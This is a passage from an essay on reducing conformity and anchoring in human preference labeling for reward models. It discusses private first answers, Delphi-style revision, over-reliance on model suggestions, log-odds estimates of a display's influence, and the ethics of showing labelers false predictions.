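Asking for a private first answer has the most support. Deutsch and Gerard found that people who wrote down an answer first were much less likely to follow a wrong majority, and the software teams with later disclosure gave more varied ratings. Asking for a reason also has support, because justification improved results in MicroTalk and reasons help whoever has to settle a disagreement. In *AlignSurvey* (2025), three researchers labeled 644 pieces of dialogue without seeing one another's work, and a senior expert used their written reasons to decide the items on which all three disagreed.

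The evidence for showing labelers each other's reasons before their votes is indirect. Students who learned others' preferences early paid less attention to the facts, and fact-checkers benefited from quoted evidence without a verdict, but neither study compared showing reasons first with showing votes first among labelers. Schaekermann and colleagues displayed a summary of the votes alongside the chat. A reason such as "A is clearer" also reveals the vote, so the software should prompt for something others can check, such as "B's second citation doesn't exist". Labelers should still give their first answer before seeing anyone else's reasons. In an early test for MicroTalk, workers who read arguments for both sides before answering were no more accurate.

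The evidence for hiding names is also indirect. Anonymity reduced errors only modestly in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, and Schaekermann and colleagues did not test a group that used real names. A team could leave out the votes, since there is little evidence that they help once labelers have seen the reasons. A team that does show the votes could let labelers revise once after seeing the reasons and again after seeing the votes, to measure each effect separately.

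Private revision extends Asch's finding that people conformed less when they wrote their answers down. Schaekermann and colleagues hid revised labels until everyone had finished, partly to prevent strategic voting. They also gave extra items to workers who had few disagreements to discuss, so nobody could save time by guessing what the others would say. A labeling team could easily do the same.

Saving both the initial and revised labels needs little experimental support, because without the initial label nobody can measure how much the labeler was influenced. Revised labels alone can be misleading. In *DeliChess* (2026), trainees agreed with the reference labels 65.4 percent of the time at first and 92.3 percent after seeing them, and the paper warns that the second figure doesn't measure independent agreement.

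Some labels would change even if labelers saw nothing new. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. A team should therefore ask some labelers to reconsider without seeing other people's choices or a model's predictions, and subtract their rate of change from the rate among labelers who do see them.

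The case for deciding in advance how to use first and revised labels rests on an analogy with scientists who register their analysis before collecting data. Otherwise a team could pick whichever set makes its model look better. A sensible default is to use first labels for agreement statistics and matters of taste, and revised labels for factual questions when labelers cite evidence for the change. Using both as separate training examples would count the same person twice.

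To save money, a team could discuss only the items on which first labels disagree and a random sample of the rest. The sample is needed because labelers can agree and still be wrong. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), reviewers changed 120 of the 511 labels on which two annotators had agreed. However, one reviewer proposed each new label before the other checked it, which the paper acknowledges may have anchored the result.

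### Comparison with the Delphi method

The procedure resembles the Delphi method, which researchers developed to collect expert forecasts. Experts answer a questionnaire and give reasons, without meeting or learning who else is taking part. A facilitator summarizes the answers, removes irrelevant material and sends the summary back. The experts then reconsider their answers, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until everyone agrees.

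Delphi and the labeling procedure both use anonymity, written reasons and private revision. But Delphi can present estimates and reasons together, while the labeling procedure shows the reasons first. Delphi also gives the facilitator a lot of influence, since a summary that leaves out the best objection can mislead everyone. Schaekermann and colleagues kept all the comments for this reason. That is manageable with groups of three, but a group of twenty would need a summary.

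For labeling, a fixed number of rounds is safer than continuing until everyone agrees, because labelers may learn that the quickest way to finish is to give in. Stopping at agreement makes sense if the group has to produce one forecast. Delphi panels also answer few questions, while a labeling project may have thousands of items, so most projects could do this much work for only a small share of them.

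### When a model is the other judge

People should also judge before they see a model's prediction. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of which were wrong. Two groups saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, one of them with a warning when the AI was uncertain. Another group had to decide first and could then change their answer. A further group had to click to see the suggestion, and another had to wait 30 seconds for it.

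The last three designs together reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but did not eliminate it. Because the main comparison combines the three, it doesn't show how much deciding first contributed. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. Buçinca and colleagues chose a task that ordinary people could do, so experts may respond differently.

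Asking labelers for a first decision takes time, and they may become attached to that decision. Suppose a labeler is right 80 percent of the time and a model 90 percent, with independent errors. They disagree on an average of 26 in every 100 items, and the model is right on 18 of those. If the labeler switches on 30 percent of disagreements, whether or not the model is right, the final labels are 83 percent accurate. Accepting the model's answer every time would give 90 percent. The team still has the independent first labels and can combine them with the model's answers in a better way.

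*WhoSaidIt* describes an example from the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators judged each text before anyone considered a model's output. A senior expert then reviewed a random sample and some items where the annotator and the model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

This protects the first label, but reviewing disagreements can still bias the final labels toward the model. Each label in this project was a yes or a no, so whenever the expert changed a label on a disputed item, the new label matched the model's. If the annotator and the model made the same mistake, the expert could catch it only in the random sample. A developer should therefore grade the model on the original labels, or on items that experts reviewed regardless of the model's prediction.

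People can also write the criteria and leave the model to apply them. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describes a tool that works this way. An expert reads some outputs and notes what a good answer must include, should include or should avoid. A model may reword these notes but can't add new criteria. It then checks every output against the expert's criteria, and the expert can see which passages it matched.

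Dietz argues that asking people to correct a model's verdict leads to rubber-stamping, while asking them for an overall score without help is tiring and produces inconsistent results. Dietz's tool is a prototype, and Dietz reports no experiment with users. The outputs an expert reads first could still shape the criteria, so Dietz suggests showing outputs in random order and hiding the system names. By contrast, in *CALICO* (2026), the model drafts the labels, and experts' comments on them become rules for later labels. This may save effort, but the experts are reacting to the model's labels from the start.

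The simplest way to prevent influence is to have people and the model judge separately, then choose which label to use. The combined system in the DeepMind fact-checking experiments used people's labels only for the 15 percent of sentences where the model's confidence fell below a cutoff. Jain and colleagues chose a cutoff that gave nearly the best result on the same sentences they used to test the system, so the system's advantage over the model alone might be slightly smaller on new sentences. A live project should also send people a random sample of the sentences the model is confident about, to catch its errors there.

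Routing is harder to justify for preferences. A model might be confident, and correct, that most people prefer answer A, but using its label would still hide the minority, perhaps 30 percent, who prefer B.

### Measuring the pull in a live project

A team can measure how much a display influences its labelers by hiding it on a random share of items. The software should still record what it would have shown. Suppose labelers choose the model's answer 60 percent of the time when they can't see it and 78 percent when they can. The log-odds are 0.41 and 1.27, so the display adds about 0.86. The team doesn't have to show labelers false predictions to run this test, and it can also use the blind items to grade the model fairly.

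The hidden items have to be chosen at random. In *GEB-Bench* (2026), people could see models' predictions throughout, and the researchers recorded whether each judgment came before or after the intended label was revealed. Judgments matched that label 86.1 percent of the time before the reveal and 60.0 percent after it. Seeing the label probably didn't make people reject it. The later judgments may have been about harder items, but it is impossible to tell without random assignment.

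A second method is to choose at random which answer the display favors. If P(A | A shown) is the share of labelers who choose A when the display favors A, then

d = ½ × (log-odds of P(A | A shown) - log-odds of P(A | B shown))

In the earlier anchoring example, labelers choose A 77 percent of the time when the display favors A and 31 percent when it favors B. Half the difference between the log-odds of these two rates is 1.0, and their midpoint is 0.20, which corresponds to 55 percent. If the display's pull is equally strong in both directions, labelers would choose A 55 percent of the time with no display.

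With 200 independent labels in each condition, the 95 percent interval around this estimate is about 0.8 to 1.2. It would be wider if a few labelers supplied most of the labels.

Pooling easy and hard items can make the estimate of the pull much too small. Suppose that, with no display, labelers choose A 95 percent of the time on half the items and 5 percent on the other half, so the overall share is 50 percent. A display with d = 1.0 moves that share to only 55 percent when it favors A and 45 percent when it favors B. The formula then estimates d as 0.21 instead of 1.0. The team should estimate d separately for close pairs, or use a statistical model that allows each item its own starting point.

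Neither method shows whether labelers are right to follow the display. Checking that still requires items with known answers, including some that the model gets wrong.

### Showing labelers false predictions

If a team chooses the displayed answer at random, some of the "predictions" are false. This deceives labelers and could cost them money if the company scores their accuracy. It also puts bad labels into the dataset if the team forgets to remove them. Labelers who find out may stop trusting the real predictions. As with the Facebook experiment on moods, accepting general terms of service is a weak form of consent, particularly for people who depend on the work.

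Telling labelers beforehand that some predictions are tests would be more honest, but it may make them more careful than usual, so the test would underestimate how much predictions influence their labels. The team should also exclude the test items from pay and performance scores, explain the test afterwards, and not run it where a wrong label could cause harm.

The team can often avoid deception. If two earlier labelers disagreed about a pair, the software can randomly choose which of their real votes to show, so the message "One labeler chose A" or "One labeler chose B" is true either way. The software can do the same with two models that disagree. This method measures the display's influence only on contested pairs, but those are the pairs on which a display changes the most labels. For uncontested pairs, hiding the display on a random share of items is usually enough.

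### Whether statistics can undo the influence

Once a team knows d, it can include it when fitting the reward model:

log-odds of choosing A = r_A - r_B + d × s

Here s is 1 if the display favored A, -1 if it favored B and 0 if there was no display. In the example above, the model would learn a difference of 0.20 between the two answers instead of 1.20. This simple correction can make data a team has already collected usable, provided that the software recorded what it showed.

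To make this correction, the team still needs to collect some labels without suggestions or with randomized ones. If every suggestion favors the longer answer, the team can't tell from the labels alone whether people like long answers or are following the suggestions. Suggestions also influence some people more than others, as the predicted ratings of jokes did, so one average value of d will correct some labelers too much and others too little.

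Even a perfect estimate of d can't restore all the lost information. A label provides the most information about the difference between two answers when the choice is close to even. If the display raises the share of labelers choosing A from 55 to 77 percent, each label carries about 28 percent less information, and the team would need roughly 40 percent more labels for the same precision. A labeler who always copies the display provides no information about the answers. A correction also can't reveal a bug that nobody looked for because two colleagues had already chosen A.

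Methods that model shared errors without blind labels, such as those for repeated quality checks, rely on assumptions about the form of those errors. They are worth using on old datasets. For new ones, hiding other labelers' choices and model predictions until each labeler has answered is usually cheaper than collecting enough data to correct for their influence later.
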